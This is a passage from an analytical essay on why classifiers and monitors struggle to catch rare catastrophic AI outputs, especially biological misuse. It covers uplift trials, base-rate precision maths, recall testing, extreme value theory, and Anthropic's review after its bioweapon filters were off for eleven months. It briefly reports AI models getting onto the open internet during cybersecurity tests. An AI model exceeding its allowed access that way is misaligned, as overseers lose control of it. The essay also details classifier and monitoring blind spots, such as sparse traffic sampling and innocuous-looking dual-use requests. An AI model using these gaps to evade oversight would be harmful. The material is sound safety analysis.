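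After statistical adjustment, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of roughly 3.5. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. The models alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that many people weren't using them as effectively as they could.

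One exception was a long design problem, on which people with models scored about the same (0.534) as people without them (0.582). The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper central to the problem, and they suspect that this removed the models' advantage. That explanation fits the argument about uplift, because a model adds little by finding a source its user already has. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, and some models refused to answer.

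The two trials used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Their tasks and participants differed, so the laboratory work may not account for the whole gap between their results. But a correct answer is only part of what an experiment requires, and the person has to supply the rest. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful source, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues also suggest that trained researchers can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, while a novice may not notice the error. The same response could therefore give a trained researcher more uplift than a novice.

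RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial with 157 participants, designed to measure uplift separately for people at different skill levels.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalyses the laboratory trial using the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models, and gives more weight to the text. For one task, participants had to choose the right components from a stock before assembling anything. The original analysis found that 56 of the 60 people who had model access and requested materials had requested the right ones. But many had asked for several components at once, and 27 of the 60 went on to use a wrong combination. Another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did (41%).

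Bad advice therefore explains some of what had looked like a lack of practical skill. This supports the view that accuracy matters a great deal, and a scorer that recognised the mistakes would have been right to rate the advice as less severe. But whether a recommendation was right depended on the stock in that laboratory, so a scorer could check it only if the participant had described the stock in the conversation.

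Both trials are also out of date as a guide to what models can do. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that many older test questions are no longer informative, while recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real risks. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience in the laboratory was never a reliable barrier. If this is right, more of the danger lies in the text than the 2025 laboratory results suggest.

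However, harm would rise less steeply than uplift in the laboratory. The forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

Trials of this kind can't provide the labels a scorer needs, because nobody can run one for each of several thousand training examples. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year. The cost works out to about $12,400 per participant. METR considers this affordable, and it may be for testing a whole model. Without a trial for each training example, labellers have to guess how much each would help, and whom.

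### Five research projects that the words did not settle

A developer with a live service has to judge individual users, and much of the relevant knowledge in biology is dual-use, meaning that the same finding can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used its Claude models for research that could have supported biological weapons. The company banned the accounts it linked to them but does not say that any of the scientists meant harm.

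| What the user wanted | What the safety classifier did | What else Anthropic weighed |
|---|---|---|
| A grant application for work to enhance a virus | Blocked the requests | The researchers appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute |
| Weeks of help with planning and analysing research on a dangerous animal virus | Kept the work to Anthropic's weakest models | Details across thousands of messages suggested that the group had real samples |
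| A complete grant application on how a family of viruses escapes the immune system | Let it through | A state-associated laboratory planned to work with live viruses |
| A catalogue of natural toxins and a system for designing new ones, with medical aims | Largely let it through | The programme had state support, in a place that had already raised concerns about weapons research |
| Redesigned toxins, presented mostly as medical research | Largely let it through | The user wanted progress reports to stay vague about which toxins they were |

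In each case, part of the reason for concern lay outside any single answer. Some of it came from the rest of the exchange, such as the request for vague reports, and some from facts about institutions and countries. These facts affect both how much harm is possible and how likely it is. A laboratory with high-containment facilities and live viruses can do more with a good experimental plan than an amateur can, and a link to a weapons programme would make it more likely that someone uses the results for harm.

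The immune escape application shows how little a text's wording can reveal about its danger. The proposed study was about how removing a gene weakens a virus. Claude drafted the application, from the central hypothesis to the statistical plan, in about an hour. Anthropic's classifier allowed it because it focused on weakening the virus, but the company notes that the same knowledge is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen the gene's function.

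The long project on an animal virus shows that the uplift also depends on the model. Anthropic judged that Claude had mostly given clerical help with analysis, study design and ideas, because the models involved could not do expert-level biology. The same requests to a stronger model could have had a more serious result.

In the two toxin cases, the classifier worked as Anthropic intended. Anthropic built it to keep novices away from known biological weapons with catastrophic potential, not to judge new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably determine a user's intent in highly technical dual-use fields. The company also wants to use information about accounts and institutions, and to provide access for verified users.

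Such context helps but doesn't necessarily settle the matter. Anthropic chose these cases itself and withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its reading of them. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, asked Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, about the cases, and Koblentz was cautious. He said that all the pathogens are current threats to public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself, and that the American military also funds infectious-disease research. To judge whether a project belonged to a weapons programme, he would want to know the researcher's publication record, the institution's affiliations, the source of the money and whether the country had an active weapons programme.

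Koblentz was just as careful about the users hiding their locations. Secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but scientists in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve may hide where they are simply to get the best tools for their work. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, and most were ordinary civilian science.

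Even a user who hides nothing may not know what their work is for. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science. If one of them had honestly described the work to a chatbot, the conversation would have given no sign of its purpose.

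## What rarity does to detection and to testing

Even if a scorer had all the context it needed about the user and made very few mistakes, most of its alarms about catastrophic outputs would probably be false. These outputs are so rare that a tiny error rate on harmless text produces far more alarms than the dangerous text does. Rarity also leaves developers with few examples to train on and too few to measure how many dangerous outputs a scorer misses.

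### Precision at very low prevalence

Let π be the prevalence, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate. Among *N* outputs, π*N* are dangerous, and the scorer flags a share *R* of them, which gives π*RN* true alarms. The other (1 − π)*N* outputs are harmless, and the scorer flags a share *F* of those, which gives (1 − π)*FN* false alarms. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

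precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*)

If ten of 100 million exchanges (each a prompt with its response) are catastrophic, a scorer with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% will catch nine or ten of them. It will also raise about 100,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 10,500 will be true.

The same scorer would do well on more common kinds of harm. The table uses the 1% prevalence from the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the two rates OpenAI found in its sample of user prompts, and the rate of ten catastrophic exchanges in 100 million.

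| What the scorer looks for | Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous outputs in the earlier example | 1% | 91% |
| Self-harm | 0.04% | 28% |
| Hateful threats | 0.017% | 14% |
| Catastrophic outputs | 0.00001% | 0.0095% |

Better recall hardly helps. Catching all ten catastrophic exchanges instead of 9.5 on average would leave precision at about 0.01%. For even odds that an alarm is true, the numbers of true and false alarms must be equal, which requires

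*F* = π*R* / (1 − π) ≈ 0.000000095

That is one false alarm per 10.5 million harmless exchanges, a rate more than 10,000 times lower than 0.1%.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He assumed a system that writes a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. He concluded that the false-positive rate, more than the ability to recognise attacks, limits what a detector can do. The catastrophic outputs in the example are 200 times rarer than the intrusions Axelsson assumed.

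An alarm with low precision can still be useful. A flagged exchange in the example is about 950 times as likely to be catastrophic as one picked at random. With about 10,500 false alarms for each true one, a developer should act on an alarm if the action prevents more than 10,500 times as much harm in the true case as it causes in a false one. Sending a request to a weaker model can easily meet that condition, but banning 100,000 customers to stop ten would be much harder to justify. When a biology classifier fires on Fable 5, Anthropic re-routes the request to Opus 5, which has less biological capability, and accepts the inconvenience to users because misuse could be catastrophic.

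At five minutes per alarm, human review of 100,000 alarms takes about 8,300 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. A company could afford this if the 100 million exchanges that produced the alarms were a year's traffic, but probably not if they were one day's traffic. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. A second automated check can remove many false alarms, though it may also remove true ones.

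### What ROC curves hide

Developers often summarise a classifier's performance by the area under its ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous output scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. It is the same whether the prevalence of dangerous outputs is one in two or one in ten million.

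If the scores of dangerous and harmless outputs follow bell curves of equal width, the scorer in the example has an area under the ROC curve of about 0.9996, out of a maximum of 1. The remaining 0.0004 is the average share of harmless outputs that score higher than a dangerous one. Among 100 million exchanges, about 40,000 harmless outputs would therefore rank above a catastrophic one on average. A specialist reading from the top would be unlikely to reach it.

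A precision-recall curve shows this problem because it plots the share of alarms that are true. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the developer can reach 50% precision only by raising the threshold until recall falls to about 23%. The scorer would then catch two or three of the ten catastrophic outputs, with about as many false alarms. The ROC curve includes this threshold too, but at a false-positive rate of about 0.000002%, which looks like zero on an ordinary plot.

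Jesse Davis and Mark Goadrich proved in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (2006) that, for a fixed set of data, one scorer's ROC curve is at least as high as another's everywhere exactly when its precision-recall curve is too. If the scorers' curves cross, the area under the ROC curve and the area under the precision-recall curve can rank them differently.

Precision-recall curves can also mislead, because precision depends on the share of dangerous outputs in the test set. If half of the test outputs are dangerous, the scorer in the example has 99.9% precision at 95% recall, compared with 0.0095% in live traffic. The areas under the precision-recall curve that OpenAI reports for its moderation model apply only at the prevalence in its test data. A developer can correct for this by measuring recall and the false-positive rate on the test set, then recalculating precision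 at a realistic prevalence. But a small test set cannot measure a false-positive rate of one in ten million.

### Too few positives to learn from

Statisticians call the rare class "positives" and the common class "negatives". Political scientists had a similar shortage of positives when predicting wars, since almost every pair of countries is at peace in almost every year. Gary King and Langche Zeng studied this problem in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001) and showed that logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events when it has few examples of them. Logistic regression is a simple classifier that adds up weighted features of a case and converts the total into a probability.

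They also showed that researchers can save most of the cost of collecting data by keeping every war and only a small random sample of the peaceful cases. This changes the balance of the data, so they correct the model afterwards by subtracting a constant from its raw score:

ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (*ȳ*/(1 − *ȳ*))]

Here τ is the true prevalence and *ȳ* is the share of positives in the sample. If a developer trains a scorer on equal numbers of catastrophic and harmless outputs, *ȳ* is 0.5. With a true prevalence of one in ten million, the constant is about 16.1. A score of 0.99 then corresponds to a true probability of about one in 100,000. Like temperature scaling, the correction leaves the ranking unchanged.

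The saving is possible because, when positives are scarce, extra negatives add very little information. Suppose a developer wants to know how the average of some feature, such as the number of technical terms, differs between dangerous and harmless texts. If the feature has the same variance σ² in both groups, the variance of the estimated difference is

σ²/*n*₁ + σ²/*n*₀

where *n*₁ is the number of dangerous texts and *n*₀ the number of harmless ones. With ten dangerous and 100,000 harmless texts, this comes to 0.10001σ². An unlimited supply of harmless texts would reduce it only to 0.1σ², while ten more dangerous texts would halve it. Harmless text does help in other ways, for instance by showing the scorer many kinds of legitimate biology. But it can't reveal what dangerous texts have in common.

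Developers often respond by reweighting, which makes an error on a positive count more in the loss, or by oversampling, which repeats the positives in the training data. Neither method adds information. If each positive counts *w* times, the average cross-entropy loss for texts that the model cannot tell apart becomes

*L* = −*wq* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

where *q* is again the share that annotators marked dangerous and *p* the model's score. The loss is lowest at *p* = *wq*/(*wq* + 1 − *q*). With *q* = 0.001 and *w* = 1,000, the best score rises from 0.001 to 0.5. However, the best score always rises with *q*, whatever the weight, so the order of the texts stays the same. For an ideally trained model, reweighting has the same effect as lowering the threshold.

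Reweighting can help real models, which are not ideal. A network trained on one positive in a million examples may end up labelling everything negative, and a higher weight counters this by making each missed positive add more to the training loss. Too high a weight may instead make the network memorise the few positives. Repeating ten examples 1,000 times each fills 10,000 rows of training data but adds no new information, and the ten may cover only two or three kinds of weapon.

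New examples can add information. Active learning finds more positives in live traffic, though mostly ones that the current scorer already rates highly or classifies with low confidence. A language model can write synthetic examples, which add whatever that model has learned about dangerous text. Both methods miss kinds of dangerous output that neither the scorer nor the language model has learned to recognize. Estimating the probability of outputs that nobody has observed is a separate problem.

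### How much a perfect test result proves

The shortage of positives affects tests just as badly. Suppose a developer has 60 known dangerous outputs and the scorer flags all of them. If the outputs are independent and the true recall is *R*, the chance of this result is *R*⁶⁰. A scorer with 95% recall would still flag all 60 about 5% of the time, so the test cannot rule out a recall of 95%.

If the scorer catches all *n* of *n* outputs, its recall is at least 0.05^(1/*n*) at 95% confidence. For large *n*, this means a miss rate of at most about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The table also gives the minimum recall if the scorer misses one output.

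| Known positives | Minimum recall if the scorer catches all | Minimum recall if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 60 | 95% | 92% |
| 300 | 99% | 98.4% |
| 3,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% |

To support a recall of 99.9%, a developer therefore needs about 3,000 known positives and no misses. At the prevalence in the example, live traffic would contain that many only after 30 billion exchanges, and someone would have to find them without relying on the scorer under test.

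Because catastrophic outputs are rare, developers write their own positive test cases, which may not be independent. If a team produces 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 scenarios, and the scorer treats all versions of a scenario alike, the test has only 30 independent cases. A perfect result then supports a recall of about 90%, not 99.9%. This calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble the dangerous outputs the scorer will later evaluate. If the test set omits one kind of danger, adding more cases of other kinds won't show whether the scorer can detect it.

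Anthropic tested a classifier for nuclear weapons queries on synthetic data. It detected 94.8% of them with no false positives, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. Since all the errors were misses, nearly three quarters of the test exchanges must have concerned nuclear weapons. Anthropic calls the test preliminary and suggests that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

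The result is encouraging, but it cannot establish that the classifier would raise few false alarms in live traffic. No false positives among 100 harmless exchanges would support only the claim that the false-positive rate is below 3%, which could still mean three million false alarms in 100 million exchanges. To support the rate needed for even odds in the worked example, a classifier would have to pass about 32 million harmless exchanges without a false alarm.

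Harmless exchanges, unlike catastrophic ones, are plentiful. A developer can run the classifier on live traffic and count its alarms, and even if every alarm is false, the count gives a ceiling on the false-positive rate. The developer can't bound recall this way, because the outputs the classifier missed are somewhere among the exchanges that raised no alarm.

### Misses that nobody counts

Reviewers spend most of their time on flagged traffic, so a miss usually comes to light only if another method finds it or if someone uses the output and causes visible harm. A fall in confirmed cases can therefore mean either that misuse has become rarer or that the scorer has become worse at finding it.

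A random check of unflagged traffic is unbiased but very inefficient. Suppose a scorer missed all ten catastrophic outputs in 100 million exchanges, and experts read a random million of the unflagged exchanges. They would have a 90% chance of finding none of the ten, so a scorer that caught no catastrophic outputs would usually pass this audit. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to read about 26 million exchanges and recognise the dangerous one when they reached it. Reading the highest-scoring unflagged exchanges first is more efficient, but it does not help find catastrophic outputs that the scorer rates near zero.

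Sampling causes similar trouble for automated monitors. Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of its models for signs that a model is misbehaving, which is a different task from scoring harmful answers. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company sampled 0.2% of one part of this traffic, and that all the cyber incidents behind its higher risk rating happened in that part. At that rate, the monitor has about a 2% chance of examining at least one of ten independent events.

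Developers can instead search all their transcripts after the fact. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for cybersecurity tests during which its models had got onto the open internet, and found four (Stan 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). Such a search can find very rare events if investigators know what they are looking for. Internet access is also a more definite search target than expert help that looks like ordinary science.

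Another solution is to compare a scorer with a stronger one. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. A short instruction prompts it to report whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful and 94% of those it rated high-priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

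These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, and recall of truly dangerous conversations could be quite different. Suppose the stronger classifier finds half of the truly dangerous conversations and self-assessment flags 94% of that half. The true recall of self-assessment could be from 47% to 97%, depending on how many it catches in the other half. If the two methods tend to miss the same conversations, as many guard models do, its recall is probably closer to 47%. Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, which is good evidence that it is useful.

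### The review of 133 million exchanges

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a gap in safeguards that led to one of the largest searches of this kind. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the classifiers that should block help with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of just rating fixed answers.

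The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing reached reviewers. For eleven months, the platforms produced no biological alarms, just as they would have if every conversation had been harmless.

Once Anthropic had found the gap, it ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message that people had sent during the period, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk:

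| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams on the same infrastructure | 757 | 63% |
| Deliberate red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses | 378 | 32% |
| Other use | 62 | 5% |

Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming ones. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but identified a handful of potentially dual-use conversations. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

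The 1,197 flagged items are transcripts, but the 133 million are exchanges, and one transcript can contain many exchanges. Dividing the first number by the second gives nine per million, which understates the share of transcripts flagged. If transcripts averaged two exchanges, there would be 66.5 million of them, and the model would have flagged about one in 56,000. If they averaged ten, there would be 13.3 million, and the rate would be about one in 11,000. Both estimates assume that the 133 million exchanges include those of Anthropic's own teams, which produced most of the flagged transcripts but may not be among the 50,000 people.

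The review weakens one pessimistic conclusion from the base-rate calculation, because false alarms did not overwhelm the reviewers. A developer with a capable model and a strict enough definition of "high-risk" can search an enormous amount of traffic and give its staff fewer than 100 transcripts to read. It is unclear how many dangerous conversations the search missed.

If Sonnet 5 had a 50% chance of catching each truly dangerous conversation, independently of the others, finding none would be compatible with up to four such conversations at 95% confidence. If the chance were only 10%, there could have been as many as 28. The review covered what people wrote, and a request can look innocent even if the answer is dangerous, so the forger's puzzle about serial numbers would probably have passed.

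The red-teaming transcripts are another weak point. The Next Web cites a footnote in which Anthropic acknowledges that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have gotten a job at one of its vendors, including as a red-teamer. Such a person's transcripts would have looked like the rest of the red-teaming. A random sample of 30 of the 378 transcripts contained nothing clearly concerning, which is reassuring, but at 95% confidence the whole group could still contain up to 34 concerning transcripts.

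Anthropic's point about short conversations depends on whether people would need weeks of sustained help from a model to build a weapon. If they would, a few brief exchanges would matter little. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that sustained use is probably more dangerous but objects that someone may be stuck on only one or a few problems, which a single conversation could solve. The length of a transcript is therefore some evidence about its severity, but a reviewer would have to know what the user was missing to rule out that a short answer was dangerous.

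Because of the gap, Anthropic now considers it more likely that similar problems exist elsewhere without its knowledge. It also raised its assessment of the risk from its models, which was "very low" in February, to "low" because the February report had not considered the human feedback platforms.

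## Why scores cannot be extended to harms never seen

A scorer may eventually process an output far worse than anything in its training data. To rank that output correctly, the scorer would have to rate it above every training example. This is hard because the scale may have no higher score, noisy labels pull predictions towards the average, and no examples show how severity rises beyond the observed range.

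### The top of the scale

A bounded scale gives the same label to every harm above its top level. The scale that Yuan and colleagues gave their grader stops at "High". *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that process both images and text, uses a scale from 0 to 10. It puts all lethal or catastrophic consequences between 7 and 10, so four scores cover everything from a single death to the loss of a city.

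Probabilities also cluster near their upper limit. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) shows that Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, gives a wide range of toxic texts nearly identical scores just below 1.

A developer could fit larger harms into the scores by using a logarithmic scale, which adds one point for each tenfold rise in the number of people harmed. Seven points would cover the range from one person to ten million. But annotators would have to judge harm to within a factor of ten, and the training data would still contain almost no examples near the top of the scale.

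### The pull of noisy labels

Suppose that severity averages 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, and that each label is the true severity plus a random error. The reliability of the labels is the share of their variance that comes from true differences in severity:

ρ = Var(true severity) / [Var(true severity) + Var(error)]

With a reliability of 0.5, half the variance is error. Suppose also that the scorer has only one label, *y*, for a certain kind of output. If severity and errors both follow bell curves, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is

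prediction = 40 + 0.5 × (*y* − 40)

A label of 90 therefore leads to a prediction of 65. This is sensible on average, because a label as high as 90 is more likely to be too high than too low. But if the true severity of some kind of output is 90, its labels will average 90 while its predictions average only 65.

More labels weaken the pull. With *k* independent labels, the weight on their average rises from 0.5 to *k*/(*k* + 1), so nine labels averaging 90 would give a prediction of 85. Rare kinds of output have the fewest labels, so their predictions are pulled most strongly, which can change the ranking. A common kind with a true severity of 70 and 99 labels would get a prediction of about 70, higher than the average prediction of 65 for the rarer and worse kind. A neural network doesn't apply this formula, but one that learns general patterns instead of memorising single labels should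 behave roughly the same way.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports reliability this low, though for ratings of conversations, not of harm. For each level that one person's rating rose, another person's rose by only half a level on average. Model judges' ratings rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 of a level, so they compressed the scale even more. One of these models still ranked the conversations about as well as a human rater did, although the comparison somewhat favoured the model. Compressing the scale therefore does not necessarily make a judge worse at ranking ordinary material.

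*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several other studies in which model raters avoided extreme scores, though some of this apparent avoidance may result from how the comparison is made. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared model and human marks, out of 1,000, for exam essays. On average, the models marked the weakest fifth of essays 62 points higher than the humans did, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. But the essays with the highest human marks include many that the human marker overrated, so even a perfect judge would have given them lower marks on average.

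### Beyond the observed range

Suppose that outputs with one, two and three correct steps do 1, 2 and 4 units of harm. Harm might double with each step, or harm from *n* steps might be 1 + *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which also gives 1, 2 and 4. For an output with ten correct steps, the first rule predicts 512 units and the second 46. No amount of extra data on outputs with one to three correct steps could show which rule is right.

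A neural network returns a number even when an input is unlike its training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on eight datasets, including one text dataset. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to drift towards a constant value. That value was close to the best single prediction for a network that ignores its input, which is the average label if the network is trained with squared error. According to the paper, unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals inside the network, so the output depends largely on the network's fixed internal constants.

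A scorer trained mostly on mild harms might therefore give a new kind of catastrophe a mild score. Kang and colleagues found exceptions to the drift, such as inputs designed to fool the network. They also used the drift by training networks to predict a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. These rewards made abstaining the best constant choice, and the networks tended to abstain on unfamiliar inputs.

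Weather forecasting allows a cleaner test of extrapolation, because researchers can remove the worst events from the training data and then compare the forecasts with what happened. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed nearly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, and tested the model on 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest category.

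The model still forecast ordinary weather and weaker storms well. But its training data included no tropical storm with a central pressure below 988 hectopascals (lower pressure means a stronger storm), and its forecasts barely went below 980, while Category 5 storms are below about 970. It forecast Hurricane Lee, a Category 5 storm in 2023, as a moderate one, with no sign that anything was wrong. A version trained with the same amount of data removed at random did fairly well, so the smaller training set was not the cause.

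FourCastNet, a weather model, did better when its training data lacked strong storms from only one ocean basin than when it lacked them from every basin, because it could learn from similar storms elsewhere. Strong storms outside the tropics, which form by a different mechanism, did not help. If harm scorers behave similarly, severe examples from one field will help in another only where the harm arises in a similar way.

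Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (*Beyond the record*, 2026) warn against concluding that AI can't extrapolate at all. A model trained with squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes. Even a perfect forecast of that average tends to be too low for events selected because they were extreme. The team therefore tested four AI systems that forecast a range of outcomes instead of one number. On heat and cold records set over land in 2022, these systems beat a leading physics-based system at almost every lead time and margin. Their advantage for wind shrank as the records became more extreme.

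Like the weather systems, a harm scorer could predict a range of outcomes, but developers have no record of the harm outputs caused that is comparable to the decades of measurements those systems learned from. The scorer would also have to extrapolate much further. A new heat record may be a few degrees above the old one, but a catastrophic output could do thousands of times as much harm as the worst training example.

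### Heavy tails

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with events larger than those on record. One of its standard methods, called peaks over a threshold, discards ordinary events and fits a curve only to those above some high threshold *u*. This works because, for a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which events exceed the threshold come to follow a single family of curves as the threshold rises. If the tail is heavy, meaning that very large events are far more common than a bell curve would allow, the simplest such curve is the Pareto distribution:

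*P*(*X* > *x* | *X* > *u*) = (*x*/*u*)^−α

Here *X* is the severity of an event and α is the tail exponent. A smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 1.2, events ten times as severe are only about 16 times as rare.

The mean severity of events above the threshold *u* is α*u*/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, and the average of a growing sample never settles because new record events keep raising it. The number of deaths can't exceed the world's population, so the true mean is finite, but any estimate of it depends heavily on the assumed maximum.

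From *n* events above the threshold, the standard estimate of the exponent is

α̂ = *n* / Σ ln(*x*ᵢ/*u*)

and its standard error is about α̂/√*n*. With 20 observations and an estimate of 1.2, the standard error is 1.2/√20, or about 0.27. The 95% interval is therefore 1.2 ± 0.53, from about 0.7 to 1.7. The data are compatible with very different tails:

| Tail exponent | Mean severity above the threshold | Chance that such an event is over 1,000 times the threshold |
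|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | infinite | 1 in 126 |
| 1.2 | 6 times the threshold | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 times the threshold | 1 in 126,000 |

A developer would need about 139 observations to rule out an infinite mean at this estimate, but nobody has even 20 measured severities for catastrophic outputs. Scores cannot replace those measurements because they have a maximum. A tail fitted to Detoxify's scores describes the limit of the scale rather than the severity of the texts.

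### Estimates for large terrorist attacks

Terrorism is a real case with far more data. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked how likely it was that an attack as deadly as the one on New York on 11 September 2001 would occur between 1968 and 2007. They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks. The New York attack killed 2,749 people by their count, and the next largest killed about 500.

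In their basic calculation, the tail exponent is about 1.4 for attacks that killed at least ten people. They report 2.4, the exponent of the density, which is one higher. The chance that such an attack kills at least 2,749 people is (2,749/10)^−1.4, or about one in 2,600. The database has 994 attacks that killed at least ten people, so the chance of at least one as deadly as the New York attack is about 32%.

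Clauset and Woodard then removed the New York attack from the data and refitted each curve to 10,000 random resamples of the rest. They also tried two other curves, whose tails eventually fall faster than a Pareto tail.

| Curve fitted to the tail | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto, threshold of ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Pareto, threshold estimated from the data | 35% | 18–67% |
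| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

All four estimates support the conclusion that the attack was not a statistical fluke. But they differ by a factor of three, and a statistical test did not show which curve fits best. A second database, which defines terrorism more broadly, gave a higher estimate of 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%.

Chemical and biological attacks are closer to what AI developers worry about, but there is much less data on them. The estimated chance of a chemical or biological attack this deadly was 2.3%, with an interval from 0 to 8.5%. For attacks with any weapon, the forecast chance for 2012 to 2021 was 19–46% if attacks continued at their 2007 rate and 4–12% if they fell to a fifth of that rate.

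These calculations treat attacks as independent draws from a process that doesn't change. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that other statisticians questioned the independence assumption and the modelling of extreme events. New technology could also change the process, so past attacks are a weak guide to what people might do with help from AI. Even a perfect estimate would give only the frequency of large attacks, which a scorer could not use to determine which of two texts is more likely to lead to one.

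### Forecasting from the highest probabilities

Researchers have made more progress on estimating how often a model will produce a rare kind of output. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets 100 refusals may still get a harmful answer on a later attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces a certain behaviour its elicitation probability, *p*. They measure *p* for a small set of prompts and use the results to forecast the highest *p* in a much larger set.

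The method first converts each probability to a score with no upper or lower limit:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above ψ falls roughly in a straight line, *a*ψ + *b*, where *a* is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores. Setting the share to 1/*n* then gives the score expected for the worst of *n* prompts:

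ψₙ = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

Suppose that one prompt in 100 scores above −2, a probability of 0.06%, and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5, a probability of 1.1%. If the highest score keeps rising by 0.5 with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst of 100,000 prompts should score about −0.5, a probability of 19%. A developer who tests only 1,000 prompts could easily be too confident, because the worst of those should have a probability of only about 1.1%.

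To test the method, the team had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from at most 1,000 prompts and checked them against much larger sets. For comparison, they also used a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten.

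| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one such output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

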